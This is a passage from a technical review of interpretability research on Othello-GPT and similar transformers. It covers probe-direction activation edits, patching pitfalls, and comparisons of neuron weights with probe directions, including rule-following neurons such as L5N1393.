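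Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single vector addition in each layer. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to flip a disc, and the direction for "empty" to erase one.

| Change to the board | Errors without an edit | Gradient-based edit | Adding a probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

They also subtracted the direction for "just flipped" from a disc that the latest move had turned over. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but smaller than that of the other edits. The network apparently uses this information too, but changing it is not enough to change the whole board.

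Edits can also show which discs matter for a particular move. Li and colleagues flipped each disc in turn and recorded how much the probability of the move fell. In the network trained on random games, the important discs were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other discs also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy.

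### Where in the network an edit works

Because both teams edited several layers at once, their results do not show which layers use the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time in their own eight-layer network. They took an unfinished game with two possible next moves, A and B, and gave the network the game continued with B. They changed one layer's activations to match the board after A, then checked whether the logits became more like those for the game continued with A. Over 50 games, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no visible effect, so the prediction no longer seems to depend on the board there, although linear probes could still decode it with 99.5% accuracy.

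*MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers that have learned several variants of Othello, describes a similar limit. Its edit rotates the residual stream so that a model processing the classic game continues as if it were playing another variant. The rotation worked at every stage of the game when applied after any of the first seven layers. When applied after the eighth and last layer, it worked well for the first prediction but became less effective as the game went on. Only the unembedding follows that layer, so an edit there can relabel the result, but no later layer can recompute it.

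Hazineh and colleagues also found that edits failed in one-layer networks, even though these networks encoded the board linearly and the smallest made legal moves about 95% of the time. They concluded that shallow networks don't use the board to choose moves, but edits made after the only layer would probably fail even if the networks did use it, because no neurons remain to work out legality from the edited board. A four-layer network with one head per layer responded to edits much like the eight-layer one.

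The network's behaviour late in the game is less clear. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that it may then rely on surface statistics, and Nanda and colleagues found some support for this. From about move 30, the correct legal moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than a fully correct board could, increasingly often towards the end. Yet when they edited the activations in every layer for 1,000 late positions, the average error was only 0.11. The board evidently still influences late predictions, perhaps alongside shortcuts that an edit to a single layer is too weak to override.

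A failed edit does not prove that the network lacks a usable representation, either. Brodjian and colleagues trained transformers on Rayworld, a simulation of two moving discs that gives the model each moment as a row of up to 128 pixels. Their probes decoded the discs' positions well, but edits along the probe directions failed to move the discs in the predicted frame. The researchers then trained a map from the true positions to the activations and overwrote one layer's activations with the map's output. This moved the discs, apparently because the map produced something close to a half-finished picture of the next frame. One can therefore control a model through a variable that it may never compute in that form.

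### Chess, and how strong an edit should be

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, edited a 12-layer transformer they had trained on 94 million online chess games. Their probes distinguish 13 possible contents of a square (six kinds of piece in two colours, or nothing). In each test they subtracted the probe direction for the piece the model was most likely to move, then measured how much probability the model gave to moves that would be legal without that piece.

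| Edit | Board used for scoring | Probability on legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 99.7% |
| None | Piece removed | 41.0% |
| Probe direction | Piece removed | 88.8% |
| Activations from six tokens later | Six tokens later | 62.0% |

The probe direction left the model's top choice unchanged in 0.05% of cases, compared with 98.75% for a random vector of the same length, so the size of the change cannot explain the effect. Davis and colleagues also tried directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. These edits scored barely above the 41.0% for no edit. They suspect that the features, which are learned without labels, do not correspond to particular pieces on particular squares.

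The effect of an edit also depends on its strength. Davis and colleagues made the added vector half as long as the normalised activations. Much weaker edits had little or no effect, and edits more than ten times as strong produced nonsense. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, Davis and Sukthankar recommend reducing the strength exponentially as the input gets longer.

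The 88.8% is limited as evidence for an internal board because the edit removes the piece that the model was about to move, and an edit that merely suppressed that square in the output would score just as well. One of Davis and colleagues' examples is harder to explain this way. After White's pawn had advanced to e4 and Black's to d5, the model assigned 75.8% probability to capturing the black pawn. The researchers added the directions for black pawns on d7 and e5 and subtracted those for black pawns on d5 and e7, to represent a board where the e4 pawn is blocked and has nothing to capture. The model then assigned 76% to moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing to moving the e4 pawn, although the researchers had not edited e4. The example also relies on linear edits being additive, a property that *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026)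 uses to change several Othello squares at once.

### How a patch can mislead

Instead of choosing $\alpha$ by hand, researchers often copy the value along a direction from one input, the source, to another, the base. For a direction $v$ of length 1, this operation, known as patching, is

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot x_{\text{source}} - v \cdot x_{\text{base}})\, v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching activations along a direction can change a network's output in the expected way even if the network does not normally use that direction.

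A two-dimensional example is enough to see why. Let the activations along $d$ be 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, and suppose that no later part of the network reads $d$. Along a second direction $n$ the activations are 0 on all real inputs, but a later neuron does read $n$. In these coordinates its input weights are $(0, 1)$. Now patch along $v = (d+n)/\sqrt{2}$ from a source at $(1, 0)$ into a base at $(-1, 0)$:

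$$x' = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The patch raises the neuron's input from 0 to 1, although that input is 0 for both the source and the base. The source and the base differ along $d$, but the output changes because of $n$, and only the patch connects $d$ to $n$. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network uses the feature.

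The mistake is visible in the neuron's input weights. Their dot product with $d$ is 0, so the neuron cannot respond to the feature. Removing the part of $v$ that does not affect the neuron leaves only $n$. Both inputs are 0 along $n$, so patching along $n$ changes nothing.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to a person the model has to name. Earlier work had shown that heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name, John, came first or second, and that later heads use it to find the other name. The MLP in layer 8 had seemed unimportant, but an automatic search for directions that strongly affect the model's output found one in the activity of that MLP's neurons. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions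 of the neurons' activity don't affect the MLP's output. For a direction in the residual stream after the same layer, the researchers instead removed the part that doesn't affect the later name-finding heads.

| Location of the direction | Fall in the preference for the right name | Fall without the part ignored by readers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% |

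A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect, while the one in the MLP loses most of it. Replacing the MLP's entire activity with that from the other sentence even strengthened the preference for the right name by 8%. The search also found an effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one does not depend on anything the MLP has learned. The researchers had further evidence for the direction in the residual stream. The heads in layers 7 and 8 write along it, and its cosine similarity with the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive is 0.78.

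In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They consider such directions facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that the test can reject a correct direction. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, which turns a number $x$ into the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and computes its output with the weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Only the third value carries $x$ to the output. Patching along the third axis from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly gives 5. But part of that axis lies in a direction that doesn't affect the output, and removing it leaves the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. By Wu and colleagues' calculation, patching along this vector gives only 1.8.

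That figure depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length makes the result 5 again. However, the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)$ then passes the test too, because removing the ignored part leaves a vector that points the same way. In this network, distinguishing the two directions requires both the output weights and the weights that produce the hidden values, which show that the network never writes to the second one.

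Wu and colleagues also think the effect in GPT-2 is too weak to matter, since the patch in the MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect is important because several components usually contribute to one signal. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, for fitting and testing each direction on a single pair of facts. Both groups still find the information about name order in the residual stream after layer 8 and trace it mainly to attention heads.

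The Othello edits are less exposed to this problem because Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to predict the contents of squares, whereas the GPT-2 search selected directions for their effect on the output. Each training step adds a weighted sum of recorded activations to a linear probe's weights, so it contributes nothing along a direction in which those activations are always zero. But a probe can give a large weight to a direction in which the activations vary only slightly, so the weights of the components that read the activations still need checking.

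### Maps that can fit any algorithm

An edit along a line can miss a feature that the network encodes in a more complicated way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that allowing nonlinear edits can create other problems. The paper studies a general form of patching that tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. For the sentences about Mary and John, the algorithm might first determine the order of the names and then choose one. The researcher trains an invertible map $\phi$ that expresses the activations in new coordinates, and reserves some of these coordinates for the order of the names. An edit copies the reserved coordinates from one input's activations to another's and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The network and the algorithm are perfectly aligned if the network's output after an edit always matches the algorithm's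 output after the same swap.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every output is reachable from each layer. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Under these assumptions, the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough map can in effect look up what the algorithm would compute and choose activations that lead to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, just as an overly powerful probe can.

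The problem also appears in practice. Using nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues aligned the algorithm for name order perfectly with language models whose weights were still random, and less accurately with small trained models that cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in a fully trained model that had learned the task. In a task that involved comparing four vectors, however, none of the maps got far above 50% accuracy for an algorithm that began by copying the first vector. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of the nonlinear maps.

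Restricting the test to linear maps may miss real representations, but without any restriction the test is uninformative. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose an intermediate restriction. This is less of a problem in Othello, where adding a linear direction works as well as Li and colleagues' nonlinear edit. The researchers could adjust the strength of an edit and the layers it covered, but they did not fit the probes to produce the right moves on unreachable boards.

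### Which explanations remain

A successful edit is the strongest evidence that the network uses the information, at least in the layers the edit covers. It also makes it less likely that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board, or that the probe found the board only because the activations were rich enough to decode almost anything. In either case, there would be little reason to expect that changing the activations along the probe direction would make the network predict moves that are legal on the edited board.

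Editing activations along a probe direction may change a quantity that is correlated with the probed one, and this is hard to rule out. Suppose that Othello-GPT encoded which lines of discs a player can capture, and that the probe direction for the square D4 overlapped with the directions for several of these lines. An edit might then produce the right moves without changing any separate representation of D4. The same could be true of edits that move a taxi to a new location on a model's internal map or change a cell in a Sudoku transformer.

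Edits along a probe direction also do not identify which components read or write the represented value. Nanda and colleagues added their vectors in every layer, so any later head or neuron might have responded, and the edit does not show which components wrote the original value. One can look for neurons that read the board by comparing the probe direction with their input weights. Finding the components that write it requires examining the output weights of neurons and the OV circuits of attention heads.

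## Comparing neuron weights with probe directions

Once a probe exists, a few matrix multiplications can show which neurons' weights overlap with the probe directions, with no need for further games. These overlaps can help identify which parts of the network respond to an activation edit.

### Reading, writing and promoting moves

Let $p$ be a probe direction, $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ a neuron's input and output weights, and $w_t$ the row of the unembedding matrix for move $t$. The comparison consists of three numbers:

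$$\cos(w_{\text{in}}, p) = \frac{w_{\text{in}} \cdot p}{\|w_{\text{in}}\|\,\|p\|}, \qquad \cos(w_{\text{out}}, p), \qquad w_{\text{out}} \cdot w_t$$

The cosine between a probe direction and a neuron's input weights measures what the neuron reads, and the cosine with its output weights measures what it writes to the encoded board. The dot product of the output weights with the unembedding measures which moves the neuron directly promotes. A cosine ignores length, so it is suitable for measuring how specialised a neuron is. Length matters for moves because a logit is itself a dot product. The interpretability researcher Clement Neo gives this reason for preferring dot products when measuring a neuron's effect on a language model's output.

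The formulas so far have left out LayerNorm, the rescaling that takes place before each reading. It subtracts the average of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation $s(x)$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g$ and adds a learned offset. The neuron's input is therefore

$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot \text{LN}(x) = \frac{\tilde{w} \cdot x}{s(x)} + \text{constant}, \qquad \tilde{w} = g \odot w_{\text{in}} - \text{mean}(g \odot w_{\text{in}})$$

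where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The vector to compare with the probe direction is $\tilde{w}$, because the probe works on the stream before rescaling. Dividing by $s(x)$ changes how strongly the neuron responds but not which squares it reads. It does affect comparisons between layers. If the stream grows as layers add to it, anything an early layer wrote becomes a smaller share of the rescaled vector. Nanda suggests that the network may let old information fade in this way instead of deleting it.

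### A neuron that reads a diagonal

Researchers count layers and neurons from 0, so L5N1393 is neuron 1393 in the sixth layer of Othello-GPT. Nanda came across it before training any probe. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed the last one from H0 to G0, which made C0 illegal. (Nanda labels rows with letters and columns with numbers starting from 0, unlike the sample game's notation.) He then copied single neurons' activations from the original run into the changed one. Copying L5N1393 alone restored 75% of the difference in the logit for C0. Nanda also looked at 3,000 positions from 50 games. In the 30 where the neuron fired most, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the mover's own. He got the idea of probing for "mine" and "theirs" from this pattern.

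Nanda reduced the probe's three rows per square, $b$ for blank, $m$ for mine and $t$ for theirs, to two directions and scaled each to length 1:

$$p_{\text{blank}} = b - \tfrac{1}{2}m - \tfrac{1}{2}t, \qquad p_{\text{mine}} = m - t$$

He considers the formula for $p_{\text{blank}}$ workable but not especially principled. *othello gpt 0* (2025) found that the two corresponding directions are close to orthogonal in a separate model trained on a 6-by-6 board, so a neuron can respond to whether a square is empty without also responding to whose disc is on it.

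The input weights of L5N1393 line up with $p_{\text{blank}}$ for C0, with $p_{\text{mine}}$ for E2, and with the reverse of $p_{\text{mine}}$ for D1. Nanda reads this as "C0 blank AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine". On the board, the three squares form a diagonal:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | blank | | |
| **D** | | theirs | |
| **E** | | | mine |

If D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds the mover's, a disc on C0 would enclose and flip D1, so the move is legal. If D1 were empty or the mover's, a disc on C0 would enclose nothing on this diagonal. The same is true if E2 were empty. If E2 were the opponent's, the mover would need a disc further along, on F3, G4 or H5. This pattern is sufficient for C0 to be legal but not necessary, because a longer diagonal or a line in another direction can also make it legal.

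The cosines identify the squares and the signs, but they do not establish the "AND". Suppose each of the three conditions adds 1 to the neuron's input when it holds and subtracts 1 when it fails. The total is 3 if all three hold and 1 if only two do. With a bias of −2 the neuron fires only when all three hold, and with a bias of 0 it fires when at least two hold. The cosines are the same in both cases, so confirming the "AND" requires looking at the bias or the neuron's activity.

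Nanda reports that the probe's directions explain 64% of the neuron's input weights. These directions span 124 of the 512 dimensions: 64 for ownership and 60 for blankness, since the four central squares are never blank. A random vector would have on average 124/512, or 24%, of its squared length in that space. If Nanda's figure is also a share of squared length, the neuron's input weights have more than two and a half times as large a share in that space as chance would predict, though 36% of their squared length lies outside it.

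Almost all of the neuron's high activations occur when the diagonal is present, but the activation is negative in many positions with the diagonal, so the rule is apparently missing some further condition. (Othello-GPT's activation function is GELU, a smooth variant of the rectified linear unit whose output can be slightly negative.) The output weights strongly promote C0, as expected, but they also slightly promote D1, which is puzzling because D1 is occupied whenever the rule holds.

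Still, the pattern appears in more than one network. *othello gpt 1* (2025) applied the same method to the 6-by-6 model and found a neuron that follows the same rule along a row, reading "F2 empty, F3 theirs, F4 mine" and promoting F2.

### A neuron that writes to the board

L5N1393 can read the board only if earlier components have written it. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study based on Nanda's probe, looked for such a component by finding a square whose decoded content changes between layers. Early in one game, the probe gave C4 roughly equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs" after the first layer, and correctly identified it as "theirs" after the second. The second layer's attention heads contributed 0.19 in the direction of "mine", and its MLP contributed −0.77. A handful of neurons supplied much of the MLP's contribution, including L1N421, which accounted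 for about 37% of the change.

The output weights of L1N421 point away from "mine" for B4, C4 and D4, the three squares below A4. In this game the neuron fired because a player had just moved to A4. About 60% of its activation came from the embedding of that move and from L0N260, a first-layer neuron that detects the move. Multiplying the two shares gives 22%, within the case study's estimate that the rule explains 20% to 25% of the change.

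The rule makes sense given how Othello-GPT encodes ownership. A player who moves to A4 may capture discs in the column below. By the time the network predicts the next move it is the other player's turn, and from that player's point of view the captured discs are "theirs". But a move to A4 may instead capture discs along row A or a diagonal, so the rule can go wrong. The case study checked it in 50 games:

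| Column after the move to A4 | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 both "theirs" | 37 | Fires correctly |
| B4 or C4 blank | 6 | Does not fire |
| B4 and C4 occupied, at least one "mine" | 7 | Fires wrongly |

The neuron therefore follows a more specific rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule needs no condition for D4 because it is a central square. The neuron fired 44 times, and in 7 of those cases (16%) it was wrong about at least one square. Later layers corrected these errors, but in six of the seven games the probe gave the right answer only after the fourth or fifth layer.

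A second neuron, L0N377, carries out the check on B4. It fires when a player moves to A4 and B4 has not yet appeared in the transcript, and its output lowers the input to L1N421 enough to keep that neuron from firing. If B4 has appeared, heads 1, 4 and 5 of the first layer copy a signal from the position of that move to the position of A4. This signal points against the input weights of L0N377 and keeps it off, so L1N421 can fire. The heads' attention patterns are fairly constant, but the content they copy becomes strongly negative for L0N377 when they attend to the token B4. The case study did not trace how a blank C4 prevents L1N421 from firing.

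Two more neurons in the second layer, L1N1845 and L1N865, also shift squares below A4 towards "theirs". The case study conjectures that Othello-GPT assembles the whole board from many such approximate rules. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) tested whether rules for flips, each specifying a direction and a number of "mine" discs before a "yours" disc, explained how the MLP layers compute flips. They did not, which he regards as mild evidence against individual neurons carrying out readable rules. L1N421 shows that one neuron can follow such a rule closely, but it does not show that most of the board is computed this way.

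### How large a cosine counts as a match

Two random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost orthogonal. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so if the vector points in a random direction, each squared entry averages 1/512. Its cosine with any fixed direction behaves like one of these entries and has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{512}} \approx 0.044$$

A cosine of 0.13 would thus be a surprising result for one neuron and one direction. But a researcher who compares all 2,048 neurons in a layer with two directions for each of 64 squares makes 262,144 comparisons, and the largest chance value among that many is about 0.2. The number of accidental matches depends heavily on the cut-off:

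| Cut-off for the cosine, positive or negative | Accidental matches expected in one layer |
|---|---|
| 0.088 (two standard deviations) | about 12,000 |
| 0.133 (three standard deviations) | about 700 |
| 0.2 | 1 or 2 |

Published studies have used cut-offs of all three kinds. In *How GPT learns layer by layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) counted neurons in their own Othello-GPT whose cosine with a probe direction for "my colour" exceeded 0.2, a threshold that excludes nearly all chance matches with random vectors. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) marks neurons in a language model whose cosine is more than three standard deviations from zero. With 9,216 neurons per layer and a single direction, about 25 neurons per layer would pass by chance.

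Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, compared neurons' input weights with probe directions for "mine", "empty", "theirs", "flipped" and "just played". They kept features more than two standard deviations from the mean and used them as a reference for judging other methods. This threshold is lenient, since about 15 of the 320 combinations of square and property would exceed it even if a neuron's weights were random.

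A neuron's weights can have a cosine with a probe direction that is far above chance even when the direction accounts for only a small part of the weights. Nanda found neurons in the fourth layer whose output weights had a cosine of about 0.3 with an ownership direction. This is nearly seven standard deviations from zero, yet the direction accounts for only $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the squared length of the weights. Reading several squares also limits a neuron's cosine with each probe direction. If three probe directions are orthogonal, the squares of their cosines with the neuron add up to at most 1, so a neuron that reads all three equally can reach only $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with each.

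Random vectors are too easy a baseline because probe directions and neuron weights both come from training on the same kind of activations, and both may align with directions in which these activations vary a lot. They could then overlap more than random vectors do even if the neuron has nothing to do with the board. A researcher can measure this overlap with a shuffled probe, which is trained on the real activations but with each position labelled with the board from another game, preferably at the same move number so that the typical number of discs stays the same. The resulting directions reflect the general shape of the activations without information about the actual board. A neuron that matches the real probe but not the shuffled one is much more likely to respond to the board.

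An untrained network also helps account for the overlap between probe directions for different squares. Li and colleagues plotted the directions of probes trained on an untrained network and found a jumbled but not completely random version of the board's grid. In the trained network, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* found that nearby squares on the same row, column or diagonal have more similar vectors. If the ownership directions for two neighbouring squares have a cosine of 0.3, a neuron with a cosine of 0.5 with one of them could have a cosine of 0.15 with the other without reading it separately. Matches with three squares in a line are therefore not three independent findings. Repeating the comparison on an untrained network, with its own probes and neurons, shows how often such lines appear without learning. Overlap does not explain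 the opposite signs for D1 and E2 in L5N1393 as easily, because a positive overlap between their directions would tend to give them the same sign.

The probe also has to decode more than which player placed a disc on each square. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared linear probes with a baseline that uses only those placements and ignores flips. The probe scored 74.5% for black and white, compared with about 76% for the baseline, and 98.6% for "mine" and "theirs", compared with about 80%. A neuron that matched a black-and-white direction might therefore be tracking only the placements.

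Low cosines would be hard to interpret if the network contained a second copy of the board that the probe had missed. To check for this, Singh and colleagues trained a probe for each square on the residual stream after the sixth layer, removed the probe's two directions from the activations, and retrained it. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate for guessing randomly among three answers. This suggests that no second linear copy exists there, although the exact figure is a little odd, because always giving the most common answer should score more than 33%.

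### Why later layers favour linear features

It may seem lucky that a neuron reads the board along the same directions as a linear probe. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture makes this likely. OV circuits and the unembedding are both linear maps. If a later part reads a feature from the stream $h$ through a linear map $W$, the value it obtains is

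$$o(h) = \phi^{T} W h = w_f \cdot h, \qquad w_f = W^{T}\phi$$

where $\phi$ selects the relevant part of the map's output. Suppose two inputs must give the same value, such as "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Their streams $h_1$ and $h_2$ then satisfy $w_f \cdot (h_1 - h_2) = 0$. They can differ in any direction orthogonal to $w_f$, but not along it. The feature therefore has to use the same direction in every context.

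The proof assumes that a linear map can recover the feature, so it doesn't show that every feature a network uses is linear. Saurez and colleagues tested the role of the linear unembedding by replacing it with an MLP in a two-layer transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97. The network reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a regular circular pattern, and there the linear probe succeeded too. A network with a nonlinear unembedding can evidently learn linear features, but it doesn't have to.

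The theorem covers OV circuits and the unembedding, and Saurez and colleagues say that features used in nonlinear gating, such as deciding where a head attends, may behave differently. MLP neurons are an intermediate case. Each neuron reads a single direction before applying its activation function, but several neurons together can decode a nonlinear feature. A linear representation of the board still simplifies the computation. L5N1393 can check three squares in one step because ownership and blankness each have their own direction. If the network stored discs as an XOR of colour and turn, other neurons would have to decode each square first.

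### Which rival explanations a match weakens

A match between a neuron's input weights and a probe direction weakens the same explanations as a successful edit. Othello-GPT learned its neurons' weights by predicting moves, without labels for the squares. If the probe had computed the board itself or had merely exploited rich activations, there would be little reason to expect those weights to match its directions. A match also makes it less likely that the information is unused, and it excludes the extreme case from the patching debate, in which no later part of the model reads the direction.

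Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama-2 models. But the models might only record which country a place is in, and the probes could then have learned the geography themselves by weighting each country's direction by its coordinates. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights had high cosine similarity with the probe directions. The weights of the best matches predicted location fairly well, although nobody had trained them on coordinates. This makes it less likely that the geography came only from the probes, but a model that represents a hierarchy of smaller regions could produce a similar result.

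Correlated properties are harder to exclude. Several neurons in the fifth layer had output weights that matched the blank directions, but matched the unembedding even better, with cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9. The blank directions overlap with the directions that promote moves because only blank squares can be legal. The neurons may therefore have been promoting moves, although Nanda at first thought they wrote "this square is blank". That interpretation was strange because the network can determine blankness from earlier moves with attention alone. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to compare the weights with both sets of directions, preferably using a probe from an earlier layer, where the network has done less to predict its move.

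A neuron's firing can also indicate one property while its output weights write another. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons whose firing best indicated that the latest move had flipped G2. The output weights of two wrote "G2 is theirs", but those of the other two did something else related to G2.

### Why a match still needs a behavioural test

Weights alone don't determine what a neuron does on real inputs. The residual stream may hardly vary along the matching direction, or the bias may keep the neuron from firing. The effects of several neurons may also cancel out. In Nanda's comparison of the games ending in H0 and G0, two neurons in the last layer had large direct effects on the logit for C0, +2.43 and −2.47, which nearly cancelled out.

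Recent language models add another complication because their neurons often have two vectors of input weights. Leaving out biases, the activation of such a gated neuron is

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

where Swish is an activation function similar to GELU. The product can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output weights instead of adding them. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the three weight vectors of each neuron in 12 models. In one model, OLMo-7B, they found a neuron whose weights suggest that it removes the prediction "again" from the stream. But after words such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate is slightly negative and the neuron reinforces "again". Gerstner and Schütze also warn against equating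 similar weights with similar meanings. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so a neuron can use two unrelated-looking vectors to check for the same concept.

A behavioural test changes a neuron's activity and measures the effect on the output. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of works of art and entertainment. They gave the model prompts about when a famous work was written, ending in "19", and held the neuron's activity at a range of values. This changed the predicted decade for every work they tried. The case study of L1N421 traced which components contributed to the board but did not switch the neuron off, so it is unclear how much the network's moves depend on that neuron.

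The tests of L5N1393 had mixed results. Copying its activity into the changed game restored most of the logit for C0, more than its direct effect on the logit could explain, so later layers must have responded to it. When Nanda did the reverse, replacing single neurons' values in the original game with those from the changed game, no neuron proved necessary. Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups. Nanda saw signs of such a backup in the last layer, where neurons that normally lower the logit for C0 lowered it less when he changed an earlier part of the network.

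## Neurons that detect legal moves

L5N1393 responds to a single diagonal that makes C0 legal. Two larger studies examined how many of Othello-GPT's 16,384 MLP neurons behave like this and how much the network's predictions depend on them.

### Neurons as classifiers of board patterns

Each pattern that makes a move legal is a straight line of $d+1$ squares: one blank, then $d-1$ "theirs", then one "mine" at a distance of $d$ from the blank. For each distance the board has room for $32(8-d)$ such patterns along rows and columns and $4(8-d)^2$ along diagonals, so the total is

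$$\sum_{d=2}^{7}\left[32(8-d) + 4(8-d)^2\right] = 1036$$

Of these, 76 start from one of the four central squares, which are never blank, so at most 960 can occur in a game. Each of the other squares is the starting point for 15 to 18 of them.

In 2024 a team of student researchers treated the neurons as classifiers of these patterns. A neuron gives a positive answer when its activation exceeds a threshold. Since one neuron may respond to several patterns, the team checked whether it fires exactly when at least one pattern from its set is on the board. If $P$ is the share of its firings that are correct and $R$ the share of relevant positions in which it fires, its score is

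$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99, which requires both $P$ and $R$ to exceed 98%. The team counted only neurons whose patterns all make the same square legal. Without this restriction, a neuron that is always active would count as a perfect detector, because every position with a legal move contains some pattern.

The neurons in layers 4 to 6 alone (counting from 0) cover 75.2% of the patterns at a cut-off of 0.99. All neurons together cover 90.6% at a cut-off of 0.9. If these percentages refer to all 1,036 patterns, 90.6% is close to the maximum of 92.7%, which is below 100% because 76 patterns never occur.

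### Removing one neuron at a time

The team then ablated each pattern neuron in games that contained one of its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, the move's probability fell by 1.5% on average, and every other square's rose by 0.03%. These are evidently percentage points, because probabilities add up to 1 and a loss of 1.5 points would raise each of the 59 other squares by about 0.025 points. If ten moves are legal and each starts at 10%, the move drops to 8.5% and its logit falls by only about 0.18.

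In layer 7, ablating a pattern neuron had the opposite effect, raising the probability of its move by 15% on average. These neurons fire when the move is legal but make it less likely, and their output weights almost all point strongly against it.

The team suspects that the training target explains this. Each move in the training games is drawn at random from the legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives each of $K$ legal moves a probability of $1/K$. When several patterns make the same square legal, several neurons raise its logit, possibly above those of other legal moves. The last layer could be lowering it to match the others. An F1 score doesn't measure these effects on the logit, since it depends only on when a neuron fires.

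### Describing neurons with decision trees

Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree for each neuron instead of choosing the patterns in advance. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from a series of yes-or-no checks on the board, such as whether D1 is "theirs". The result of each check determines the next one, and the last result gives the predicted value. The trees could use 320 facts: the three possible contents of each square, the square of the latest move, and the discs it flipped. They trained the trees on 6,000 games and allowed at most four checks per prediction.

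In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation ($R^2 > 0.7$) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. This is a much looser standard than an F1 score of 0.99, so the count is not comparable with the 610 pattern neurons. The trees are also limited to four checks, which is enough to confirm a pattern with $d = 2$ or $d = 3$, but 440 of the 1,036 patterns involve five or more squares. Some neurons outside the 913 may therefore follow rules too long for the trees.

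Singh and colleagues also tried to predict each neuron's activation with a weighted sum of a few board features, but this worked less well than the trees. A weighted sum rises with each condition that holds, while a neuron that computes an "AND" stays near zero until all of them hold. The trees' better predictions are therefore some evidence that the neurons compute an "AND", which cosines between weights and probe directions cannot establish.

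Each path through a neuron's tree to a high predicted activation is a list of conditions that must all hold, and a tree may have several such paths. L5N1393's rule, "C0 blank, D1 theirs, E2 mine", would be one path. Singh and colleagues wrote a program that takes a rule of this form and finds every neuron whose tree predicts a high activation when the rule holds.

### Comparing firing with weights

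A tree can include a square that the neuron does not read, simply because the contents of that square tend to go together with those of squares it does read. To check for this, Singh and colleagues compared the most important features of each tree, $F_{\text{tree}}$, with the features whose probe directions match the neuron's input weights unusually well, $F_{\text{weights}}$. They used two measures:

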